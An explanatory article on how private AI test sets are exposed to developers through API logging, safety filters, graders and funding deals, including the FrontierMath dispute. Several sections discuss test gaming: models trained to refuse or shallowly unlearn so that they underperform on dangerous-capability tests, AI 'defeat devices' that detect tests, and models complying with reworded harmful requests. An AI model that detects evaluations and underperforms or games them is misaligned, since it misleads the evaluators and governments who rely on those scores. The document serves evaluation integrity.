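# Exposure of private AI test sets to the developers being tested

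## Why testing a closed model can reveal the test

A private test set is a collection of unpublished questions or tasks that an outside evaluator uses to measure what an AI model can do. The set is exposed when the model's developer receives the questions in readable form. This usually happens through testing itself, because the evaluator has to send the questions to the model, which normally runs on the developer's servers. After that, later scores on those questions are harder to trust, and questions about weapons or cyberattacks may themselves be dangerous to share. A developer can also see questions earlier by paying for them, as OpenAI did with the mathematics test FrontierMath.

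Each item in a test set pairs a question or task with a reference answer or a scoring rule. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing advanced AI, puts hundreds of questions to a model in its automated benchmarks, so a single run can expose a lot of test material. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on their own. Some developers publish their weights, and an evaluator can then download them and ask every question on its own computers. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) call secrecy "trivial" in that case.

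The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access through an API (application programming interface). The evaluator's program sends each prompt to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. Encryption hides the prompt from third parties in transit, but in an ordinary API the server decrypts it before the model processes it. The model owner therefore receives the benchmark in plain text, as Trask and colleagues put it.

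Evaluators could avoid the problem if developers lent them the weights. But the weights of the most capable models represent a huge investment and could do harm in the wrong hands. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of such weights to protect a benchmark. Evaluators can't insist on getting one because, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, outside testing rests on voluntary agreements, and a developer that dislikes the evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. In its announcement *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, says that either the company takes the risk by sending out its model or the evaluator takes it by showing the company its test.

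It is unclear how often testing a closed model exposes the test to its developer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write for Google DeepMind that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept outside tests confidential. Google has an interest in that claim, since evaluators test its models. Trask and colleagues, many of whom also work at Google, make the same claim but concede that such arrangements might not prevent an accidental leak into training. Neither document describes a case in which a developer took questions from an evaluator's API traffic, though an outside evaluator would have trouble telling if this had happened.

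### Five stages of exposure

A test "leak" can mean anything from a prompt passing through a server to a model memorising the answers. Each stage of exposure affects scores differently and requires different proof.

| Stage | Effect on scores | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Sent: the item reaches the developer's servers | None by itself | The evaluator's own record of the request |
| Stored: a copy remains after the model has answered | None by itself, but later use becomes possible | The developer's storage records, or an inspection of its systems |
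| Seen: an employee reads the item | None by itself, but the employee now knows what the test asks | Access logs or testimony |
| Used to guide development: staff choose data, settings or a release version with the item or its score in mind | Can shift later scores even if the item never enters the training data | Internal records; a gap between scores on old items and on fresh ones of equal difficulty is indirect evidence |
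| Trained on: the item or a close copy enters training | Usually raises later scores on that item; training the model to refuse it lowers them | The training data, or output in which the model reproduces the item |

An ordinary API call does not change the model's weights, so the first score from a fresh private set is normally sound, and the risk is to the scores of the developer's next version. However, a developer that knows who is asking could serve the evaluator a different version from the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues list this kind of swap among the reasons evaluators need to know exactly which version they are testing.

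The stages also don't have to follow one another. An automated process can train on stored prompts that no employee has ever read, and an employee can read a few questions and then commission practice material on the same topics without copying any of them. Sending is the only stage the evaluator can prove alone. For storage, it has to take the developer's word. Even if a contract requires zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering, compliance is hard to check from outside, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt whether an evaluator could verify it.

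It is easy to overlook that a test can guide a developer's choices even if no model trains on it. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers, where one leading developer tried 27 private variants and then published the top scorer. Choosing the best of 27 results tends to overstate the winner's ability, even if no variant has trained on the leaderboard's questions. A developer that repeatedly learns its score on a private test set could exploit it in the same way.

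Sometimes there is direct proof that a model was trained on a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants, and lets them keep writing after they have answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given problem 66 of HumanEval, a public set of programming problems. It answered the problem, then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, which programming skill alone cannot explain. But because HumanEval is public, the model could have encountered it almost anywhere on the web, so this result is not evidence of a leak through an API. A model that fails to recite an item may still have trained on it.

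Below, "contamination" means only this last stage, in which test items or close copies have entered a model's training and changed its score. "Exposure" is much broader and begins as soon as the developer receives a test item.

### Two reasons to keep a test secret

Evaluators want secrecy partly to keep scores valid. A test samples an ability that extends far beyond its questions, and a model that has seen those questions in training may answer them well without having the ability. Isaac and colleagues compare this to a student peeking at an exam paper. The same concern applies to scoring methods. UK AISI keeps details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed", according to *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, which it published under its earlier name. In an example from Bucknall and colleagues, a developer who knows that the evaluator will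 score a classifier only on the share of true cases it catches can make it flag nearly everything, which raises the score but makes the classifier worse.

Another reason to keep a test private is to contain dangerous information. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has to contain questions, and often answers, that experts would not publish. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require "access to very sensitive knowledge".

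The two reasons differ in what counts as harm. Storing a question does not affect the score if nobody reads it and it never influences development or training. Containment fails as soon as the question is stored, because the hazardous text is then on a machine that the evaluator does not control and that an intruder or a careless employee might open. A developer's assurance that it will not train on the prompts therefore addresses the main concern about a mathematics benchmark, but only part of the concern about a biological weapons test.

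### Which way the score moves

Developers want high scores on a capability ranking, and exposure to the test tends to raise them. The incentive reverses for a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that developers and governments widely use these tests to trigger conditional safety plans. A high score can therefore bring extra safeguards or a delayed release, so the developer benefits from a low one. Some consumer products raise or lower their results during tests, whichever benefits the manufacturer. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) compares smartphones that boost their performance during common benchmarks with diesel cars that cut their emissions during an emissions test.

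A developer that knows the questions in a dangerous-capability test can easily lower its model's score by training the model to refuse those questions or by trying to remove the knowledge they require. Either method may leave the model's answers to similar questions unchanged. Trying to remove the knowledge can make the result misleading even if the developer does not intend to cheat. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that shallow "unlearning", a failed attempt to delete dangerous knowledge, may instead teach a model to underperform on tests while it retains the ability.

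A model may refuse a request but comply with a reworded version of it. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) put 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, an existing set of unsafe prompts, to two commercial models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of them and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers then generated reworded versions of the requests, and an automated classifier flagged 312 cases in which a model appeared to comply with a reworded request after refusing the original, 126 for Claude and 186 for GPT-5.5. These cases are only candidates, and the human check of whether the rewording had kept the harmful intent covered a sample of 150 prompts. The result shows that a refusal rate on a familiar list can be a poor guide to requests just outside the list. A developer who had patched the list would produce the same pattern, but the result does not show that either company did so, since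 a model might simply generalise badly.

If virology questions and their answers enter the training data unnoticed, the next model will probably do better on that test and look more dangerous than it is, whereas deliberate patching makes it look safer than it is. An evaluator who knows only that the questions leaked cannot correct the score, because they don't know whether it is too high or too low. A falsely low score is more serious, since it may lead a developer or a government to leave out a safeguard that the model needs.

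### The mutual privacy problem

Developers have secrets of their own, and Bucknall and colleagues use set notation to state how the two sides' demands collide. Let M be the model owner and E the evaluator. I_M and I_E are the sets of information that each of them has, and these may overlap. Within its own information each party has a private set, P_M or P_E, that it wants to keep from the other. The developer wants P_M ∩ I_E = ∅, meaning that the evaluator knows nothing in P_M, and the evaluator wants P_E ∩ I_M = ∅. Each party also has a required set, R_M or R_E, which consists of things the other party has and which it may demand for the evaluation to go ahead. Conflict can then arise in two places:

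- P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅: the evaluator requires something that the developer wants to keep private.
- P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅: the developer requires something that the evaluator wants to keep private.

Either condition alone is a privacy problem, and the two together make a mutual privacy problem. (The paper's verbal explanation of P_M ∩ R_E swaps the two parties, but the formulas are sound.) "Information" here includes access to models and datasets, as well as assurances, such as that a private set has stayed private.

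Suppose a government institute has written 150 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. It wants to keep the questions, the reference answers and the scoring rule private (P_E). To measure what the model knows, the institute needs a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide the knowledge. It would also like to find out whether similar questions were in the training data. Both requests (R_E) concern things the developer wants to keep private (P_M), since an unsafeguarded model could do harm if it escaped and the training data is commercially and legally sensitive. The developer also wants assurance that the institute stays within the agreed limits and handles the model securely. If it gets that assurance by watching the prompts, the 150 questions become part of what it asks to see (R_M), and each side is then asking for something the other wants to keep private.

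The developer in this example needs to know that the institute is behaving properly, and reading the prompts is only the easiest way to find out. A method that gave the developer this assurance without showing it the prompts would remove the conflict on that side. Double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot see the test items and the evaluator cannot see the weights, aims to do this. The notation also defines the problem by what each party demands, so it misses that an API puts the questions into I_M even if the developer has never asked to see them.

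One objection to giving the evaluator this much privacy is that the public should be able to scrutinise evaluators too, because a secret test may be a bad test. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling and suggest accrediting evaluators, or varying openness with the sensitivity of the subject. Another objection is that developers know their models best and could help. Anthropic staff quoted by Bucknall and colleagues realised, after reading an audit by the evaluator now called METR, that they could have made it more successful had they known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that fuller access would secure much of that benefit and preserve the evaluator's independence, although the evaluator would have to rediscover some of what the developer already knows. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on developers giving the access they are least willing to give.

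### The Volkswagen comparison

Bucknall and colleagues use an example from the car industry to show what knowledge of a test can do. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. The software recognised a test when the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure closely matched the official procedure. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* traces the first doubts about the emissions to an analysis from outside the government, by a West Virginia University team and the International Council on Clean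 Transportation, a non-governmental organisation. Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation.

The comparison fits in that a maker who knows the test in detail can satisfy it and defeat its purpose. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) builds a general definition on this. A defeat device detects the test, covertly changes behaviour in response, and so gains on the stated criterion (the number the test reports) rather than the intended one (the property the test exists to measure). Of the paper's thirty AI cases, twelve shift the model's output upward and twelve downward. The paper counts contamination as one of the upward cases, which stretches the idea a little, since a model can remember an answer without detecting anything.

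EPA's remedy for emissions cheating applies in part to AI testing. Krisher and Daly (2015) reported criticism that the agency's procedures were predictable and outdated, which had made cheating fairly easy. On 25 September 2015, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might add tests under normal driving conditions, but it did not say which. "They don't need to know," the agency's Chris Grundler said, as quoted in Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*.

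Researchers could test a Volkswagen on the road without the company's involvement, but a closed model stays on its maker's servers, so an evaluator cannot fully copy that approach. Bucknall and colleagues observe that an AI developer would probably not need software to detect a test, because developers usually know when tests are taking place and control the system throughout. An evaluator could use an ordinary customer account to hide who they are, but the developer would still receive the prompts in readable form. A further difference matters more for the design of private tests: a regulator can drive the same secret route many times without the carmaker learning much from it, while an evaluator reveals a secret question to the developer by asking it.

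## What happens to a test question sent through a developer's API

A question that reaches a developer's servers passes through several systems, and some of them keep a copy. How long they keep it depends on the developer's terms, the evaluator's settings and whether an automatic filter flagged the question. The example below follows one of the 150 virology questions described earlier, which the institute sends to an OpenAI model under the company's standard terms of late 2026.

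### The path of one question

The evaluator's script sends the developer a request containing the question, the name of the model, any instructions and a key that identifies the institute's account. The reference answer can stay on the institute's computer, because the model doesn't need it to respond. At this point the developer can learn who is asking and what they ask, but not which answer the evaluator counts as right.

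The request arrives at a gateway, where a server removes the encryption that protected it in transit. This server may belong to a subcontractor, whose equipment can then handle the readable text for a moment. For example, when customers choose processing in the United States or Europe, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to keep decryption inside the chosen region.

The request then goes through a safety classifier, an automatic filter that flags, blocks or reroutes prompts and outputs that look hazardous. OpenAI sorts requests by level of risk and may hold back an answer while it runs further checks. If the request fails them, the evaluator gets no answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* lists biology and cybersecurity as the two subjects that can trigger an extra check in the API. The company adds that an extra check does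 not by itself mean it has found a violation.

If the question passes, the model computes an answer. The servers may cache some of the intermediate numbers to reuse when a later request begins with the same text. OpenAI stores these numbers encrypted for at most 24 hours on the machines that ran the model. The cache holds numbers, not text, so it matters much less than the logs.

OpenAI may keep two readable copies of a test question after its model answers. The first is for the customer's convenience. The Responses API, a common way to send prompts to OpenAI's models, stores response data for at least 30 days unless the evaluator sets the "store" option to false. The second copy is in OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log, which may contain the prompt, the response and the classifier's verdict. OpenAI keeps this log for up to 30 days by default. Setting "store" to false doesn't affect the log, and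 evaluators need OpenAI's approval to keep their prompts out of it.

Some API features store data until the customer deletes it. At OpenAI, these include the platform's evaluation tool, uploaded files, and batches, in which a customer submits many prompts together and collects the answers later. An evaluator who uses the evaluation tool may give OpenAI the reference answers as well as the questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stores batches for 29 days.

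People probably never read most prompts, but they are more likely to read a virology question. When monitors detect biology-related activity that looks unsafe, OpenAI blocks the response and starts an automated review, which its staff join when needed. The evaluator can't tell from the API's response whether anyone has read the question.

OpenAI does not train on the question unless the institute has agreed to share its data. It deletes its abuse log of the question within 30 days, unless a filter flags the question or a law requires a longer period. But institutes usually run a test set more than once. An institute that repeats its test every month sends a new copy at about the time OpenAI deletes the old one, so OpenAI nearly always holds the whole set.

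### Standard retention at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's pages are not quite consistent on how long the company keeps an ordinary API prompt. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that prompts are automatically deleted within 30 days. *API and data retention* says that the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except for its Covered Models, a group of its most capable models, where it requires 30 days of retention. An evaluator with no special agreement should plan for 30 days with any Claude model, because that is the longer of the two periods.

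Google keeps prompts sent through its Gemini API for 55 days, along with any context the customer adds and the model's outputs, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, last updated in April 2026. Google offers this API directly to software developers. Its cloud business sells the same family of models on different terms.

Google can also keep a copy in a log meant for the customer's own use. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, this log is on by default for the Interactions API. For the Generate Content API, it is on by default only in projects created on or after 26 October 2026. An evaluator who runs an old testing script in a new project can therefore have test questions logged that the old project did not log. The customer can turn the log off or shorten its retention period from 55 days to as few as seven, but neither change affects the separate abuse log.

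The table compares the standard terms for paying API customers in late 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | Up to 30 days in the abuse log; often another copy for at least 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days in the abuse log; sometimes another copy for up to 55 days |
| Flagged prompts and answers | Longer than 30 days where reasonably necessary to prevent harm, with no fixed maximum | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | 55 days, with no separate period for flagged content |
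| Training without the customer's consent | No | No | Only models that enforce Google's policies |

These periods are promises, which an outside evaluator can't verify.

### When the developer may train on the questions

Early chatbot users often unintentionally gave developers permission to train on test questions. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 academic papers that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and compared how the researchers had accessed the models with what OpenAI's data policy allowed at the time. The ChatGPT website was the main concern, because OpenAI could use conversations there to improve its models. They estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI in roughly the first year after the models' release.

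The count measures how much data OpenAI was free to train on, which may be more than it used. It also depends on what the papers disclosed, since researchers who did not say whether they used the website or the API are hard to classify. Still, the survey showed that many researchers who were careful about their results made the easy mistake of paying little attention to how they accessed the model.

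Sending test questions through the API is now safer than sending them through the website was. OpenAI says its rule against training on API data without consent took effect on 1 March 2023. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar default for its commercial products. An evaluator who pays for API access and changes no settings therefore gives neither company permission to train on the test.

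Free access is different. The April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* let Google use what people submit to its free services, including the Gemini API's free quota, to improve its products, and let human reviewers read it. In late 2026, Google still refers to these terms and says they cover training its models. A student who tries a private test on the free quota before paying for the full run has already given Google permission to train on those questions.

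Developers also offer discounts in exchange for data. Google's Contributor Tier takes up to 50% off the price of selected models, including Gemini 4 Argon, if the customer lets Google use the traffic to develop its products and machine learning. OpenAI gives some customers free tokens, the words and word fragments it charges for. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* sets the allowance at up to 1 million tokens a day across a group of larger models and 10 million across a group of smaller ones. Accounts in the two lowest usage tiers get a quarter of that. If each of the 150 virology questions took 500 tokens, including its answer, the whole test would use 75,000 tokens, well within the smallest daily allowance of 250,000.

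OpenAI lets customers who share their evaluations with it run up to seven a week for free, and it may use the shared data to measure the quality of its models and to inform later evaluation and training. This can suit a business that wants future models to do better at its own tasks. But it defeats the purpose of a private benchmark, because the evaluator gives up the secrecy of the questions in exchange for free runs.

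OpenAI's sharing settings are off by default, and only an owner of the customer's account can turn them on. That protects an evaluator with its own account. A research group on a university's account is more exposed, since the account owner might turn sharing on for every project to save money without knowing one of them contains a private test. The group should check its project's setting before each run, because the owner can change it at any time.

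Testers can also give permission by accident through feedback buttons. If a user rates a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists such feedback alongside its Development Partner Program, in which customers agree to share their sessions. A tester who gives a wrong answer a thumbs-down may hand over the test question with the rest of the conversation. Evaluators normally send questions by script and never see these buttons, but staff often try a few questions by hand first.

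### Flagged questions

A good dangerous-capability test consists largely of questions that a safety filter should flag, and the most sensitive questions are the most likely to be flagged. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, much longer than unflagged ones, and the classifier's scores for up to seven years. If a filter flags one of the virology questions in November 2026, the text could remain on Anthropic's systems until November 2028 and the score until November 2033. Anthropic states that these retention periods apply even to customers with a zero data retention agreement.

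Storing flagged material longer makes sense for a developer looking for criminals, because it needs evidence to investigate them. But this is the opposite of what an evaluator needs, since the developer deletes the harmless questions within weeks and keeps the hazardous ones. The developer has trouble telling evaluators from criminals by their traffic alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. An evaluator testing those safeguards may do the same.

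Google lets authorised employees look at flagged content and confirm or correct the filter's decision. Under its policy, it may also select a whole project for manual review if the project "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". A run of 150 questions about growing viruses could easily fit that description, so Google's staff might read many of them together and see what the test covers.

Google may use the logged material to train the models that enforce its policies. A February 2026 copy of Google's *Abuse monitoring* ruled out using abuse logs to train any AI model, and the April 2026 version added the exception for policy enforcement.

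Training a filter on test questions can distort a later result even if the main model is never trained on them. A test of the model and filter together would show fewer harmful answers, much as if the model had been trained to refuse those questions, but equally dangerous new questions might still get through. The terms allow this kind of training, but they are not evidence that Google has trained a filter on any evaluator's questions.

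OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for API customers contain no comparable exception, but Anthropic's consumer terms do. If a safety filter flags a consumer's conversation, Anthropic may use that conversation to better detect and stop misuse, including by training models. An evaluator who pastes a few hazardous questions into the Claude app to see how the model responds is covered by the consumer terms, even if the institute has a commercial account for the main test.

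Flagging can also interrupt the test. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It describes these steps for GPT-5 and says it currently restricts suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. An institute that spreads its virology test over two weeks could lose access halfway through.

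Even a complete run can give a misleading score if the filter withholds some of the answers, because a block, like a refusal, doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. The evaluator's script should therefore record blocked requests separately instead of scoring them as wrong. OpenAI offers a special access programme for life sciences work that needs a less restricted version of its services, which could solve this problem for evaluators it approves.

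An evaluator who thinks a block was a mistake has to be careful not to expose the test question when reporting it. OpenAI suggests the thumbs-down button for individual responses and says this feedback helps improve its systems. For repeated blocks, it asks customers to send the request ID and a short, redacted description of the task, without proprietary data. The written report is better for a private test because the evaluator can leave the question out.

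### Graders and tools

A second company often receives the test along with the tested model's developer. Many tests ask open questions whose answers a simple program can't score, so the evaluator sends the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer to a second model for grading. If an Anthropic model takes the virology test and an OpenAI model grades it, Anthropic receives only the questions, while OpenAI receives the questions and the correct answers.

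Grading a test with an AI model can expose more than running the test does, because the grader receives the reference answers as well as the questions. If an institute tests an Anthropic model and uses an OpenAI model as the grader, any strict terms it has negotiated with Anthropic do not bind OpenAI. The reference answers may also be the most hazardous part of a biology test, and OpenAI may keep them longer if its safety filter flags them. When the institute later tests an OpenAI model with the same questions, it can no longer assume that OpenAI has never had the answers. Using a grader from the same company as the tested model limits the exposure to one company, but gives that company the answers.

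To avoid this, an evaluator can run an open-weight grader on its own computers, although that grader may be less accurate than the best closed models. The evaluator can also write questions that don't need a model to grade them. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, the model must return a grid, which a program can compare with the correct one. A program can also grade multiple-choice questions, but they are a poor way to test whether a model can guide someone through a laboratory problem.

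Web search can expose a question to parties other than the developer. A model with a search tool writes a query that may repeat a distinctive phrase from the question or most of its text. The search company receives the query, and if the model opens a page, the website's owner learns which address it requested. Anthropic warns that even under zero data retention, publishers may keep such addresses and other details of the request under their own policies. OpenAI says that data sent to outside services, including MCP servers (outside programs that give a model access to tools or data), falls under those services' retention policies.

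ARC Prize Foundation does not enable web search in its tests because the tool could leak unpublished tasks to the web, according to its *Official Testing Policy*. This restriction matters little for the foundation's puzzles, which measure reasoning rather than research, but it would make a dangerous-capability test less realistic, because someone who wants to misuse a model can let it search. OpenAI's search tool has a mode that uses a cache instead of live internet access, which should keep queries from reaching outside websites. Preview versions of the tool ignore that setting, so evaluators need to check which version they are using.

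### Cloud resellers and routing services

Many organisations buy access to a model from a cloud company rather than from its developer. Who holds the prompts then depends on which company manages the service, which is easy to miss. Google Cloud sells Claude models in two forms. Anthropic manages one and handles the data under the same retention policy as in its own API, while Google manages the other and handles the data under Google's terms. Similarly, Anthropic is responsible for the data in Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon is responsible for it in Amazon Bedrock.

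Whether a prompt is kept can depend on whether it was sent through the developer or a reseller. Google's cloud business logs prompts to ordinary Gemini models for human review only if its filters detect suspicious activity. It then keeps them for up to 90 days and does not use them to train any model, including filters. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Google keeps all prompts sent through its Gemini API for 55 days. It would therefore keep fewer of an evaluator's harmless questions if they were sent through its cloud business instead, but might keep questions that set off the filters for longer.

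Google has stricter rules for the most capable models it resells, such as Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. It logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the model's developer has approved an exemption. Google and the developer both scan the logs for abuse with automated tools. Sending test questions to these models through Google's cloud therefore gives Google access to the questions and may not keep them from the developer.

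Anthropic and Google describe this arrangement differently for some Claude models. Anthropic says that when a customer uses a Covered Model in Google's cloud, retained data stays there. Google says that customers of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 must agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs without moving them out of Google's cloud, but neither company states this explicitly on its pages. An evaluator with hazardous questions should ask both companies who can read the logs.

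Routing services offer many developers' models through a single API and pass each prompt to the company that runs the chosen model. The router has to handle the prompt in readable form, so the evaluator depends on the router's retention terms as well as that company's. If several companies host the same open-weight model, a router may also send different questions from one test to different hosts. ARC Prize Foundation rarely verifies a competitor's result if that would require sending its unpublished tasks to an API it does not trust.

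### Court orders to preserve logs

All three companies reserve the right to keep data beyond their usual deletion schedules if the law requires it. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what OpenAI's models had produced.

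OpenAI said at the time that the order covered ordinary API traffic but not customers with a zero data retention agreement. If an evaluator had sent a private test on standard terms that May, expecting OpenAI to delete it in June, the order would have required OpenAI to keep it. OpenAI no longer had to save new logs after 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved under the order.

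A preservation order does not give a developer permission to train on the logs. It matters mainly for hazardous questions, because they remain in storage for an unknown time and lawyers or technical experts in an unrelated case may gain access to them. The evaluator can't prevent such an order and may learn of it only after sending the questions. Zero data retention customers were exempt because OpenAI had not stored their prompts and so had no logs to preserve.

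## Funding, ownership and the FrontierMath dispute

Before an evaluator sends any questions through an API, it has to decide who will pay for them, who will own them and who may read them. These decisions are separate. A developer can fund a test without receiving any questions, and an evaluator can let a developer read some questions while keeping ownership of them all. OpenAI paid for and owned the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and could read most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this when OpenAI announced a record score.

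### The commission

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, built FrontierMath. It wanted original problems that the best models could not yet solve and whose answers a program could check. Epoch offered mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, so 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000 before salaries and checking. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided technical expertise as well as money.

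Epoch later described the agreement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch asked for that permission before it launched FrontierMath, but it didn't name OpenAI when it announced the benchmark on 7 November 2024. The problems came in three tiers, from hard undergraduate work to questions an early doctoral student might explore. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems and guessed that AI might be unable to solve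 them for several years.

The contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or put them into online editors such as Overleaf. These rules gave them good reason to think that no AI company would read the problems, unless it found them in its own API logs.

### The o3 score and the January 2025 dispute

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a livestream that every available model scored below 2% on FrontierMath, while o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, and using more usually raises the score. OpenAI had run the test itself and had the solutions to the problems it used.

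By then Epoch had permission to name its funder. It added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the solutions.

In January 2025 a contractor complained in a forum post that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's funding, and passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to much of the set, but said that it had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material and that Epoch kept a separate set of problems private so that it could test independently. The Decoder also reported both assurances in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with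 o3*.

The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. It did not prohibit OpenAI from testing several unfinished versions of a model on the problems and developing whichever scored best. One contributor to the discussion pointed out that nobody outside the company could easily check even a written promise.

Epoch had not finished the separate set of problems it needed to check OpenAI's score when OpenAI announced it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was "currently developing" the set. He personally believed the 25% score was genuine and that OpenAI had not trained on the problems, but he said Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had run its own test. Epoch's later clarification said it was still "finalizing" a held-out split of 50 problems.

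Besiroglu had called the held-out problems unseen by OpenAI. But under the terms in the clarification, OpenAI would own these 50 problems too and would receive the questions without the solutions. Without the solutions, a developer can't simply train a model on the right answers, but it could still pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, or see which branches of mathematics they cover and collect more training material on those.

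### What the contributors knew

Epoch has described its communication with contributors in slightly different ways. Besiroglu said the contract barred Epoch from revealing who the funder was or what it could read, and that Epoch told some mathematicians an AI lab was paying without naming it. In its clarification, Epoch said the contract never prevented it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it disclosed the relationship with OpenAI only to contributors who explicitly asked. Under all three accounts, Epoch was free to tell every contributor that an AI company was paying.

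That information could have changed a mathematician's decision. Some people accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would from a large company. Others may have wanted to help the public see how fast AI was advancing without giving a developer a tool to speed it up. Agreeing to write a problem for a secret test does not mean agreeing to let one of the tested companies use it, especially when the writer must keep the problem secret from everyone else.

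### Epoch's test of o3

Epoch released its own result for o3 on 18 April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). The model scored about 10%, less than half of what Chen had claimed in the livestream. But BusinessGhana noted that the results OpenAI published in December had also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's.

Epoch suggested several reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and work in steps. OpenAI's figure might also have come from a different set of problems, with 180 from the November 2024 version, whereas Epoch used 290 from the February 2025 version. OpenAI added that it had tuned the released o3 for speed, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

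The low score is some evidence against cheating. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, and a model that had memorised them should have scored far above 10%. This argument applies only to the released o3, not to the version OpenAI tested in December. For the December score, the best evidence is that OpenAI had little time with the problems. If it used the 26 November version of FrontierMath, it had less than four weeks before the announcement, though it may have received some of the problems earlier. Nat McAleese of OpenAI also said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

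### What OpenAI can read

OpenAI also commissioned a harder set, Tier 4, which Epoch launched in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, each turning several weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. The best model at launch scored about 5%. Epoch published two problems as samples and kept the other 48 private.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* contains the most complete description of OpenAI's access before the corrections of 2026. No other developer had access.

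| | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

In Tiers 1–3, Epoch withholds the solutions to 53 problems from OpenAI but not the problem statements. In Tier 4, it withholds both the statements and the solutions for 20 problems, which is much better protection because OpenAI can't prepare for questions it hasn't read.

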